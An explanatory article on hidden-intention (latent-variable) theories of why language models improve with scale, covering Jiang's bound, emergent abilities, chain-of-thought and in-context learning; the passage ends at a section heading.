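# Hidden-intention theories of why language models improve with scale, and what they explain about emergent abilities

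## Background: language models, scale and emergent abilities

Hidden-intention theories try to explain why language models improve as they grow. They assume that a writer has something in mind, such as a point to make, a topic or a skill to apply, and that this shapes the words, which are all the reader sees. A model would predict the words better if it could infer what the writer had in mind. *A Latent Space Theory for Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Jiang, 2023) uses this idea to explain emergent abilities, which are abilities that large models have and small ones lack.

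### Next-token prediction and the loss

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its output depends on its parameters, which are numbers that start out random and change during training. In pretraining, the first stage, an algorithm runs the model over a huge body of text, with no explanation of what the text means, and at each position adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

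Pretraining loss measures how well this has worked. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of 0.2 gives 1.61, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 1 gives zero. The average over all the tokens of a text is the pretraining loss, also known as cross-entropy or log-perplexity.

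The loss can't reach zero, because people are not that predictable. Suppose that writers follow "I really like" with "chocolate" half the time and with "coffee" the other half. A model with exactly these probabilities still has an average loss of ln 2, or 0.69. A model that puts 0.8 on chocolate and 0.2 on coffee has an average loss of 0.92. The difference, about 0.22, is its excess loss, written Δ: the pretraining loss minus the lowest value any model could reach. In general Δ is the average KL divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another) between the true next-token distribution q and the model's distribution p:

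$$\Delta = \text{average over } h \text{ of } \sum_{v} q(v \mid h)\,\log\frac{q(v \mid h)}{p(v \mid h)}$$

Here h is the text so far and v runs over the possible next tokens. Δ is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree.

Next-token probabilities also fix the probability of a whole text x, since they multiply:

$$p(x) = p(x_1)\,p(x_2 \mid x_1)\cdots p(x_T \mid x_1,\dots,x_{T-1})$$

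Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the token losses over a text add up to −log p(x). Lowering the loss therefore means raising the probability that the model gives to its training text as a whole. This is maximum-likelihood estimation, and it estimates q(x), the probability of the text x among all the text that people produce. In a theory of hidden causes, q(x) is the marginal distribution, which is the probability of x summed over every hidden cause that could have produced it. The training objective doesn't include these causes, and Jiang stresses that next-token training has no explicit link to meaning. Any benefit that such a theory predicts must therefore come from estimating q(x) accurately. A model could match q exactly only if it were flexible enough to represent q and had unlimited data and an optimiser that finds the best fit, so for real models Δ stays above zero.

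### The scaling law

"Scale" covers the number of parameters N, the amount of training data D (in tokens), and the computation spent on training, which researchers count in FLOPs, single arithmetic operations. For the usual architecture the computation is roughly 6ND. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted their final losses with one formula:

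$$L(N,D) = L_0 + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

L₀ is the loss of an ideal predictor, which they identify with the entropy of natural text and estimate at 1.69. The second term is the penalty for having only N parameters, with A = 406.4 and α = 0.34. The third is the penalty for training on only D tokens, and so for a finite number of steps, with B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. The last two terms together are the excess loss. Doubling the parameters cuts the parameter penalty by about 21%, doubling the data cuts the data penalty by about 18%, and the curve has no kinks.

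Gopher and Chinchilla, two models from the same laboratory, illustrate the formula. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla used about the same computation, but had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives a loss of about 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. Chinchilla's total loss is less than 3% lower, but its excess loss is nearly a fifth lower. Chinchilla also beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks, including by more than seven points on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects.

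The formula predicts average loss from N and D, but not which tasks a model will be able to do. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also found that the formula's errors in predicting loss grew as the gap in computation widened between the runs used to fit it and the runs to be forecast.

Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect what models learn after pretraining. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward models for good answers. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with roughly equal pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. A theory of what pretraining teaches can't be expected to explain that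 difference by itself.

### Hidden causes and Bayes' rule

A latent variable, usually written θ, is an unobserved quantity that helps generate the data. For text, θ might be what the writer meant.

Take the message "The chicken is ready to eat." The writer may intend to call people to dinner (θ₁) or to report that a bird is hungry (θ₂). Suppose that dinner is the more common thing to have in mind, with probability 0.9 against 0.1. These are the prior probabilities. Suppose too that someone calling people to dinner picks exactly these words once in a thousand times, and someone with a hungry bird twice in a thousand. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, the probability of each hidden cause once the text x is known:

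$$q(\theta \mid x) = \frac{q(\theta)\,q(x \mid \theta)}{q(x)}, \qquad q(x) = \sum_{\theta'} q(\theta')\,q(x \mid \theta')$$

The denominator is the marginal probability of the message, 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.002 = 0.0011. The posterior probability is 0.82 for dinner and 0.18 for the hungry bird, so dinner is still more likely.

Then a second message arrives: "Fetch the grain." Suppose this message follows a call to dinner once in a thousand times and a report of a hungry bird once in twenty. The old posterior is now the prior, so the weight for dinner is 0.82 × 0.001, or about 0.0008, and the weight for the hungry bird is 0.18 × 0.05, or about 0.009. Dividing by their sum gives the hungry bird a probability of 0.92, up from 0.18, which makes it the more likely reading.

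That sum, about 0.01, is also the probability that "Fetch the grain" comes next, given the first message. A language model that has learned the marginal distribution of such exchanges must give the second message this same probability, which a reasoner would get by weighing the two intentions. The model need not contain anything that stands for dinner or for birds. A big enough lookup table would produce the same number, so good prediction doesn't show how the model arrives at it.

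### Learning and reasoning in the prompt

In-context learning means performing a task from examples in the prompt, without changing the model's parameters. A user might type three film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", and then a fourth without a label; a capable model continues with the right label. This practice, also called few-shot prompting, became popular with OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. In a latent-variable view, the three labelled reviews are clues to what the writer of the prompt wants.

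Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its final answer. The user either includes worked solutions among the examples or asks for step-by-step reasoning. The model predicts each step from text that includes the steps it has already written, which breaks a long problem into a series of shorter ones. This doesn't change the model's parameters either.

### What "emergent" means

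The word "emergent" had an older use in the study of complex systems, where it described behaviour of a whole that is hard to predict from its parts, as with an ant colony. In that sense, everything a neural network can do is emergent. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that programmers specify the learning algorithm, and the abilities arise from training without anyone designing them. Addition would be emergent in this sense even if it had improved steadily from the smallest model to the largest.

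In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave "emergent" the narrower meaning that most of the later debate is about. They called an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They gathered published results and looked for tasks on which scores stayed near random guessing over a long range of scales, then rose well above it.

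Arithmetic is the best-known example of an emergent ability. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation. The score jumped at 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² FLOPs. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump at 68 billion parameters and 10²³ FLOPs.

Another case is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3, given one example, did no better than chance even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective, and proposed a model that reads text in both directions. Google later scaled up PaLM, a model of the same general kind as GPT-3. PaLM did better than chance without that redesign, at 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, about eight times GPT-3's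 computation.

Prompting techniques can be emergent too, if they help only large models. Wei and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompting overtook ordinary prompting at around 10²³ FLOPs. *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022), a Stanford HAI summary that two of them wrote for a general audience, puts the crossover on grade-school mathematics at 10²² FLOPs, which suggests that such thresholds are imprecise. The threshold for an ability can also vary between models. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters scored above chance on 14 tasks where LaMDA, with 137 billion, and GPT-3, with 175 billion, did not, even though the PaLM model also used less computation. Better data may be part of the reason.

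It is easy to confuse the claim that an emergent ability appears sharply with the claim that smaller models do not predict it. As CSET observes, the bare definition mentions neither, though the 2022 paper plainly relies on both. A sharp change can still be predictable, as when water boils, and a gradual improvement can be unexpected. Wei and colleagues infer from an ability's absence in small models that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from them. That is reasonable for the test score itself, since scores that stay flat at chance give no sign of a later rise, but it doesn't follow that small models give no warning of any kind.

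In an appendix, Wei and colleagues measured the loss on the correct answers as well as the score for six emergent tasks. The loss improved with scale even among small models that scored near chance. The models were improving in some way before their scores rose, which is one reason some researchers doubt that the jumps are real. But Wei and colleagues could not tell from the improving loss at what scale a score would rise sharply.

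Four years later the difficulty looks much the same at far higher levels of ability. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. The test text was a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, so the values do not compare with Hoffmann's. A Chinese news report, 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, lists what came at each level:

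| Loss on OpenAI's test text | What the models could do |
|---|---|
| about 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 (GPT-4) | effective chain-of-thought reasoning |
| below 0.8 | transformative work in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics |
| about 0.76 | solving long-standing open problems in mathematics |

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) estimate that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. Later training also contributed to the abilities listed in the table, so the table doesn't show that loss alone determined when they appeared. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying of the graph that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted where on it each capability would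 appear.

Loss falls smoothly as parameters and data increase, but particular abilities seem to appear late. What does a small further drop in Δ change that lets a model do a task it could previously only guess at, and why does this happen for that task at that point?

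## The view that scale lets a model infer the writer's intention

Jiang argues that a model that matched the true probabilities q(x) exactly would continue a message almost as if it had been told what the writer meant. A model gets closer to this as Δ falls. On this view, abilities appear late because they require a close match to q(x), which only large models achieve.

### Intentions and messages

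In Jiang's account of language, a writer first forms an intention θ, with probability q(θ), and then chooses a message x to express it, with probability q(x | θ). A longer text is a series of such messages, and each new intention depends on the earlier ones. Jiang assumes only that intentions exist, without specifying what they are or how many there are.

Andreas (2022) had put forward a similar idea a few months earlier in *Language Models as Agent Models*. Writers have beliefs about the world and desires about how it should be, which lead them to form intentions to communicate, and these intentions produce text. In one of Andreas's examples of failure, a GPT-3 model had to continue a story whose narrator never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, and it added that the mother always made it for them in childhood. Each sentence is fine by itself, but no writer with one consistent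 set of memories would produce both.

Andreas also tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia with three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article lists ten propositions that its single author believes. Andreas trained a small recurrent network, an older kind of language model, on 10,000 of these articles without author labels. Of the articles the network generated, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and the remaining 36% only with an O-type author, which is close to the equal shares in the training data. A linear classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network in the average state for A-type articles,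 89% of its output was A-type.

So a network can learn a hidden variable that nobody labelled, because the variable helps with prediction. This one did so at a tiny scale. If real models need billions of parameters to infer intentions, that must be because real intentions are far more numerous and harder to tell apart than three types of author. Andreas also warns that some text has no particular intention behind it, and that automated processes write some of it. A model trained on the web has to predict that text too.

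### Ambiguity and the sparse joint distribution

People write to be understood, so a message should usually reveal the intention behind it. Jiang uses this idea to define ambiguity. Let θₓ be the intention that produced the message x. A language is unambiguous if the probability of θₓ given x is always 1, and ε-ambiguous if that probability is always at least 1 − ε(x), where ε(x) is the ambiguity of the message.

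The joint distribution of intentions and messages can be laid out as a table with a row for every intention and a column for every message. Each cell holds the probability q(θ, x) that a writer has that intention and sends that message, and each column adds up to q(x). In an unambiguous language, every column has a single nonzero cell, which equals q(x). In an ε-ambiguous language, one cell in each column is at least (1 − ε)/ε times as large as all the others together, or 19 times when ε is 0.05. Jiang calls a table like this sparse.

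The column for "The chicken is ready to eat" contains 0.0009 for the call to dinner and 0.0002 for the hungry bird. The message's ambiguity is 0.18 if the writer meant dinner and 0.82 if the writer meant the bird, because ambiguity depends on the writer's intention as well as the words.

Jiang uses sparsity to connect the statistics of text to meaning. Training teaches a model only the column totals, q(x). But if each column has only one sizeable cell, its total is nearly the value of that cell, so a model that has learned q(x) has, in effect, also learned the important part of the joint distribution.

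Jiang justifies the assumption of low ambiguity by arguing that language exists to convey information, but does not measure ambiguity in real text. Many short messages are ambiguous. "Fine", for example, could express many different intentions. The definition allows for this by giving each message its own ε(x), but the theory guarantees very little about the ambiguous ones.

### The main bound

If a reader knows the writer's intention θₓ, the right distribution for the next message y is q(y | x, θₓ). A language model has only x. Jiang's main result is that if the model matches the marginal distribution exactly, its prediction differs from the reader's by no more than the ambiguity of x.

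The proof takes a few lines. An exact model predicts q(y | x), which is an average over all the intentions that the writer might have had, weighted by their posterior probabilities:

$$q(y\mid x)=\sum_{\theta} q(\theta\mid x)\,q(y\mid x,\theta)$$

Write δ for the total posterior probability of the wrong intentions, and r(y | x) for the average prediction under them. The sum then splits in two:

$$q(y\mid x)=(1-\delta)\,q(y\mid x,\theta_x)+\delta\,r(y\mid x)$$

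Subtracting q(y | x, θₓ) from both sides leaves

$$q(y\mid x)-q(y\mid x,\theta_x)=\delta\,\big[\,r(y\mid x)-q(y\mid x,\theta_x)\,\big]$$

The bracket is a difference between two probabilities, so it lies between −1 and 1. By definition δ is at most ε(x). For an exact model, with p = q, this gives

$$\big|\,p(y\mid x)-q(y\mid x,\theta_x)\,\big|\le\varepsilon(x)$$

Jiang's proof treats the odds against the true intention as at most ε, but they can be as high as ε/(1 − ε). The difference is negligible when ε is small, and averaging over the posterior avoids the problem.

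In the chicken example, someone who meant dinner follows up with "Fetch the grain" one time in a thousand. An exact model gives that message a probability of about 0.01. The gap of 0.009 is well inside the bound of 0.18, but the model's probability is ten times too high for someone who meant dinner. Any single reply of more than a few words has a probability far smaller than ε(x), so the bound, which limits absolute differences, hardly constrains it.

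The bound is more useful for sets of replies, such as all replies that take the message as a call to dinner. By the same proof, the total probability an exact model gives any set differs from the ideal by at most ε(x). The largest such difference over all sets is called the total variation distance between the two distributions, so this distance is also at most ε(x). If someone who means dinner writes "The chicken is ready to eat", an exact model will therefore give the suitable replies a total probability within 0.18 of the ideal.

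### Where scale comes in

So far the model has been exact. Jiang needs two further results to argue that large models come close to this.

The first concerns what a network can represent. In *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?*, Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2019) proved that transformers, the design behind most current language models, can approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences on a bounded domain as closely as one likes, provided they have position information. Jiang infers that some sufficiently large transformer can represent q(x). The theorem doesn't establish how large the network must be for English, or whether training will find it.

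The second is the consistency of maximum likelihood. By the law of large numbers, the average log-probability a model gives to its training text approaches a fixed value as the text grows. That value is highest when p = q, because any other model has a positive excess loss. The best-fitting model therefore approaches q as the data grow without limit, provided the network is large enough to represent q. A network of fixed size would approach only the best distribution it can represent, so the argument needs parameters and data to grow together. Jiang also has to assume that training finds the best fit, and relies on an earlier argument, also by Jiang, that simple optimisation methods succeed when the network is large enough.

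*Unveiling the Statistical Foundations of Chain-of-Thought Prompting Methods* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives rates for this convergence in a related model of language. If the true distribution is smooth enough, there are transformers whose approximation error shrinks exponentially in the fourth root of their depth. One part of the error from limited data falls only with the fourth root of the number of training documents, so halving it takes sixteen times as many documents. Another part grows with the size of the network, so a bigger model with no extra data can have a worse guarantee. The paper sets aside whether training finds the best fit. Its bounds are upper limits on the error, and a real model may do much better, but the bounds don't change abruptly at any size.

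Jiang closes by describing three regimes. For small models, the gap between p and q can be arbitrarily large, and the theory doesn't apply. As parameters and data increase, the gap eventually becomes small enough for emergent abilities to begin. Further scale then strengthens them. This part of the theory is meant to explain emergence, but it is the least developed. The convergence argument supports the first and third regimes well enough, but it doesn't establish where the point between them lies, or even that there is one.

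### What the theory implies for finite models

A version of the main bound for real models makes the difficulty easier to see. Write TV for total variation distance. It obeys the triangle inequality: the distance from the model to the ideal reader is at most the distance from the model to q(y | x) plus the distance from q(y | x) to the ideal reader. Therefore

$$\mathrm{TV}\big(p(\cdot\mid x),\,q(\cdot\mid x,\theta_x)\big)\;\le\;\mathrm{TV}\big(p(\cdot\mid x),\,q(\cdot\mid x)\big)+\varepsilon(x)$$

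The first term on the right is the model's error in estimating the probabilities of text, which scale reduces. The second is the ambiguity of the message, which scale can't reduce, since even a perfect model can't tell from "The chicken is ready to eat" alone which meaning the writer intended. A clearer prompt can reduce the ambiguity, and Jiang shows that adding examples to an ambiguous prompt can make it clearer. Hu and colleagues prove a similar bound for chain-of-thought prompting, with a pretraining error and a prompting error that remains even for a perfectly trained model. They measure error by KL divergence, which doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so their prompting term needs an extra correction.

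Pinsker's inequality connects the first term to excess loss. It limits the total variation distance between two distributions to the square root of half their KL divergence. Since Δ is the average KL divergence for the next token, the average next-token error satisfies

$$\text{average TV}\;\le\;\sqrt{\Delta/2}$$

An excess loss of 0.02 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) gives an average error of at most 0.1. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula puts the excess loss at about 0.30 for Gopher and 0.25 for Chinchilla, so the bounds for those models are 0.39 and 0.35. These bounds are weak, and they apply to only one token. Over a reply of T tokens, the KL divergences add up and the bound grows to √(TΔ/2). At Δ = 0.02, it reaches 1 after 100 tokens and so guarantees nothing.

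The bound falls smoothly as Δ falls, and Δ falls smoothly as parameters and data increase. If the parameter penalty were the only source of excess loss, halving the bound would take about 59 times as many parameters. Since the curve doesn't bend at any size, something else must set the point at which abilities begin in Jiang's second regime.

Thresholds may come from the task itself. Suppose that people would answer a question correctly with probability 0.6 and give one particular wrong answer with probability 0.4. A model whose error on that question is below 0.1 is certain to rank the right answer first, while a model with a larger error may not. In general, success is guaranteed when the error is below half the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely answers, so different tasks would have different thresholds. But Jiang doesn't use this argument, and the theory doesn't provide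 the gap or the model's error on each question, both of which the argument needs.

The average excess loss, Δ, constrains what a model does on common kinds of text but is a poor guide to what it does on rare ones. If three-digit sums make up one token in a thousand, an average excess loss of 0.02 nats is compatible with an excess loss of 20 nats on the sums, which would mean the model can't do them at all. A model could also be excellent at sums long before its average loss looked good.

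The sums raise a more basic problem for the theory. A model's prediction can be wrong because it gives the wrong weight to each intention, or because it mispredicts what a writer with a given intention would say. The first term of the bound combines these two errors. With "348 + 275 =" there is hardly any doubt about what the writer wants. A small model that fails here can't produce the answer, 623, and inferring the intention more accurately wouldn't help. For arithmetic, then, the theory amounts to the claim that larger models predict text more accurately. It explains more when the difficulty is in working out what someone is asking for.

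### Jiang's simulation

Jiang tested the theory on an artificial language whose true probabilities are known. The language has six intentions arranged in a circle. After each message, the writer keeps the same intention with probability one half and otherwise moves to the next one. Each message is 20 letters long and uses an alphabet of 18 letters. In the unambiguous version, each intention has three letters of its own, so a message made of a, b and c can come only from the first intention. To make the language ambiguous, Jiang gave every letter a small chance of being followed by one that belongs to another intention.

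The model was a three-layer transformer with about 21 million parameters that processed text one character at a time. Jiang varied the amount of training data and the block size, which is the number of characters the model can process at once (32, 64 or 128). The gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones shrank quickly as the training data increased, and was slightly smaller with larger blocks. The effect of block size is consistent with the model using context to infer intentions. The previous message narrows the current intention down to two candidates, and a block of 32 characters holds only about one and a half messages, while a block of 128 holds about six.

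Jiang then compared the trained model's continuations of a partial message with those of a writer whose intention was known. The difference was small for the unambiguous language and rose slightly with ambiguity, as the main bound requires.

All of this fits the theory, but it doesn't test the claim about parameters, because the parameter count never changed. The model was also very large for its task. Six intentions, each with an 18-by-18 table of letter transitions, come to 1,944 probabilities, and the model had more than ten thousand parameters for each probability. The simulation included no task that a smaller model might fail and a larger one pass. It shows that a transformer with enough data can learn a simple language with hidden causes, much as Andreas's encyclopedia did.

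### Why writing out steps helps

Jiang extends the theory to chain-of-thought prompting. A worked argument is a series of messages x₀, x₁, …, xₘ, where x₀ is the question, xₘ is the conclusion, and each message has its own intention. In a well-known example, the question is how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with five and buys two more cans of three. One step is that two cans of three make six, and the next is that five and six make eleven.

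In an unambiguous language, the probability that the conclusion comes straight after the question is

$$p(x_m\mid x_0)=q(\theta_m\mid\theta_0)\,q(x_m\mid\theta_m)$$

If the conclusion is many steps away, few writers go directly from θ₀ to θₘ, so the transition probability q(θₘ | θ₀) is tiny and the model is unlikely to produce the conclusion. With the steps in the prompt, the probability becomes q(θₘ | θ₀, …, θₘ₋₁), which is much larger because the last step is short and occurs in many texts.

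Jiang also proposes an explanation of how language models generalise. Two arguments about different subjects can follow the same chain of intentions, and their probabilities then share the factor q(θ₁, …, θₘ). Jiang argues that training on one argument raises this factor and so makes the other more likely too. This is plausible, but it doesn't follow from Jiang's model, because training could instead raise the first argument's probability by making its particular wording more likely, which wouldn't affect the second.

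The comparison between the two transition probabilities is flawed because the second case already includes the correct steps. A model that answers a new question has to write the steps itself, and may get them wrong. Suppose that it takes the right first step with probability 0.7, and that it reaches the right answer with probability 0.9 after a right first step and 0.1 after a wrong one. Its chance of success is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.66, whereas Jiang's comparison uses 0.9.

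For an exact model this matters a great deal. Let z stand for the steps and y for the final answer. Then

$$\sum_{z} q(z\mid x)\,q(y\mid x,z)=q(y\mid x)$$

Sampling the steps and then the answer gives, on average, the same distribution of answers as drawing an answer directly from q(y | x). In the example, an exact model that skipped the steps would also succeed with probability 0.66. Hu and colleagues prove the corresponding result for their model, which is that the answers of a perfectly trained model, averaged over the steps, follow the posterior average over tasks. The small value of q(θₘ | θ₀) doesn't contradict this, because it reflects how rarely people state the conclusion immediately, not how often they are right when they do.

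A request for steps can therefore help an exact model only by changing the distribution it samples from. Any other gain must come from imperfect learning, and both kinds of gain occur.

#### When the prompt changes the distribution

A request for steps might change the model's output distribution simply because people who show their working are right more often. Worked examples can also reveal what the task is. Hu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a prompt in which "The US" leads to 2 and "France" to 66, and asked about Japan. The model failed when it had to guess the rule from these pairs. When the examples made the rule obvious by including the step that the US has area code 1 and so the answer is 2, the model correctly answered 162, twice Japan's code of 81.

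Hu and colleagues prove that, for an exact model, examples with steps are at least as good as examples without them on average across tasks, because they carry more information about the task. On a particular task, they can be worse. In one test, GPT-4 had to add or subtract the longitudes of cities without being told that longitudes were involved. It got 59.5% right with ten plain examples and 81.5% with full working. When the only "working" in the examples was true but irrelevant facts about a city's population, its accuracy fell to 2.5%. Hu and colleagues interpret this as an exception that their theorem allows. One would also expect this result if GPT-4 copied the form of the examples and wasn't weighing evidence about the task in the ideal way.

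Tutunov, Grosnit and colleagues (2023), in *Why Can Large Language Models Generate Correct Chain-of-Thoughts?*, extend Jiang's theory to ambiguous languages, which Jiang's treatment of chain-of-thought prompting leaves out. They add a second hidden variable above the intentions, the context c, which stands for the kind of reasoning involved, such as arithmetic or common sense. Each new intention depends on the context and on everything before it. The ambiguity of a worked example Z is now the posterior probability that the reader has the context or any of the intentions wrong. With N worked examples from the true context c*, and all contexts equally common to begin with, they prove that

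$$\big|\,p(\text{steps}\mid x_0,Z_1,\dots,Z_N)-q(\text{steps}\mid x_0,c^*)\,\big|\;\le\;\frac{2\,\varepsilon(x_0)}{1-\varepsilon(x_0)}\prod_{k=1}^{N}\frac{\varepsilon(Z_k)}{1-\varepsilon(Z_k)}$$

If the question has an ambiguity of 0.5 and each example has an ambiguity of 0.2, the bound is 0.5 with one example and about 0.03 with three. If each example has an ambiguity of 0.5 or more, adding more doesn't lower the bound. The examples must be even less ambiguous if some contexts are more common than others. When the true context is nine times as common as the rarest alternative, for instance, the proof requires each example's ambiguity to be below 0.1.

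Tutunov and colleagues explain how examples can get a model to produce the right kind of reasoning, but not why reasoning in steps works better than answering directly, because they assume an exact model and never compare the two methods. They also ran no experiments.

#### When the model has learned imperfectly

Jiang's remark that direct transitions are rare in the training text is much more convincing as a point about learning, which Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) develop in *Why think step by step?* Their example is the question "What is the climate of France's capital?" Pages about France name the capital, and pages about Paris describe its climate, but few pages connect France directly with the climate of its capital. A model may therefore have learned both facts well without learning to combine them well. Writing "the capital of France is Paris" first lets the model replace one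 unfamiliar inference with two familiar ones.

They prove this for a simple chain of variables Y₁, Y₂, …, in which each variable depends only on the one before and the training data contain only neighbouring pairs. The learner minimises its loss plus a penalty that pulls it towards equal probabilities for everything. For neighbours, it learns a mixture of the true probabilities and equal ones. For variables that never occurred together, it has no examples of the pair, so its direct estimate is uniform. An estimate that passes through the variables in between keeps some of the true relationship and so has a smaller error.

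The researchers also trained small transformers on samples from ten artificial worlds. Each world had 100 randomly connected variables, each either 0 or 1. For 25 pairs of strongly related variables, the researchers made sure that the two variables never appeared together in training. They then asked each model for the probability of one variable in a pair given the other, either immediately or after the model had generated values for other variables it selected.

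Whether the extra steps helped depended on the training data. When each training sample covered a small neighbourhood of connected variables, generating intermediate values gave clearly better estimates than answering directly. When each sample covered nearly all the variables, the steps didn't really help. When the neighbourhoods didn't match the true connections, the models had no reliable short inferences to chain together. For related pairs that had appeared together in local training data, direct answers were already almost perfect. Where direct answers failed, the models tended to fall back on how common each value was overall, which the theorem doesn't account for because it has them fall back on equal probabilities.

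Writing steps also reduced the amount of training data a model needed. A model trained on neighbourhoods and allowed to write steps came very close to the true probabilities after about 120 million tokens. A model that saw the relevant pairs together in training and answered directly needed more than three times as much training to do equally well.

Real language models show a similar pattern. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), Balesni, Korbak and Evans trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". The models recalled each fact perfectly. Asked in which city Russ's spouse was born, they usually answered correctly if they could write out the steps. Without steps they did no better than chance, even though the training data included 450 sets of facts with such questions and their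 direct answers. In the two models where the researchers could measure loss, it was about the same for the correct answer as for a random one. The models could answer directly if both facts had appeared in the same training document or were both in the prompt.

Co-occurrence doesn't fully explain the results. Balesni and colleagues also taught models one invented fact, such as that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, and asked who created Kevin's favourite programming language. The models often answered correctly without writing out intermediate steps, although no training text could have connected Kevin with Python's creator. A fact learned in pretraining seems to be easier to combine with others than one learned in brief later training. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews studies that looked inside models for the cause, and which found that a model often retrieves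 the connecting item correctly (Hay, in the example above) but its later layers then fail to use it.

These results suggest why chain-of-thought prompting helps only large models. Small models get even the short steps wrong, so writing them out doesn't help. Larger models get the short steps right but the long jumps wrong, so they gain a lot from writing the steps out. If imperfect learning were the only reason for this gain, the gain should shrink again as models approached q. Balesni and colleagues see signs that, for two-hop questions about real people and places, the gap between answers with and without steps narrows in larger models. However, they caution that models may have memorised some of those answers, and they consider the effect of scale unclear.

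A 2023 result by Feng and colleagues, cited by Tutunov and colleagues, also gives a reason to expect that the gain never disappears. It concerns a class of arithmetic problems. To answer them directly, a transformer would need a depth that grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the problem, but a fixed depth is enough if it writes out the steps. The universal-approximation theorem is consistent with this, because it doesn't limit the network's size. For long enough problems of this kind, no transformer of practical size would match q in a single pass, however much data it was trained on. Much of the benefit of written steps would then come from extra computation rather than from inferring hidden intentions.

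### Instruction tuning as a change in transitions

A freshly pretrained model continues text, and the likeliest continuation of an instruction isn't always a reply that carries it out. A question might come from a list of exam questions, for example, in which case another question should follow. Developers therefore train models further on responses that people have marked as good or bad. Jiang describes this in the same terms as chains of thought. For an unambiguous instruction x, an exact model's reply y has the probability

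$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{\theta} q(\theta\mid\theta_x)\,q(y\mid\theta)$$

In effect, the model picks an intention for the reply, given the intention behind the instruction, and then puts it into words. If the instruction is ambiguous, the equation still holds to within ε(x). Pretraining sets the transition probabilities q(θ | θₓ) to match what people tend to write next, including offensive and harmful replies. Further training makes transitions to bad intentions rarer.

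This would explain why a modest number of marked responses can change a model's behaviour so widely. One transition applies to every instruction with the same intention, so correcting the model on a few phrasings corrects it on all of them. Jiang concludes that the ideal method would change only the transitions and leave q(y | θ) alone, which would keep the fluency the model acquired in pretraining.

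Jiang did no experiment on this part of the theory, and it would be hard to test. The equation gives only the sum over intentions, and many combinations of transitions and wordings add up to the same replies. If a model becomes more polite after further training, an observer can describe that as a new choice of intention or as a new way of expressing the old one, and can't tell which is right from the model's output alone. Developers who wanted to follow Jiang's advice would face the same problem, since nobody has a list of the intentions and Jiang doesn't say how to adjust the transitions between them without disturbing anything else.

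## The view that examples in a prompt select a concept already learned

Jiang's theory grew out of an earlier one by Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021). Their paper, *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, tries to explain only in-context learning. Its running example is a three-line prompt: "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability, although nobody trained it to learn from lists of examples and few documents look like this prompt.

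Xie and colleagues argue that the model already knows the task. It has learned from biographies that a person's name tends to be followed by a nationality, and the examples only indicate which of its learned patterns applies. Task recognition means using examples to identify a task already met in pretraining, whereas task learning means using them to acquire a mapping from inputs to labels that pretraining never contained. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar distinction to the whole field and classes Xie and colleagues' theory as recognition.

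The hidden cause in this theory is a concept shared by all the text in a document, whereas Jiang's intentions can change from one message to the next. To predict the end of a document well, a model has to infer the concept from the beginning, and it can then infer the concept behind a prompt in the same way.

### Documents as hidden Markov chains

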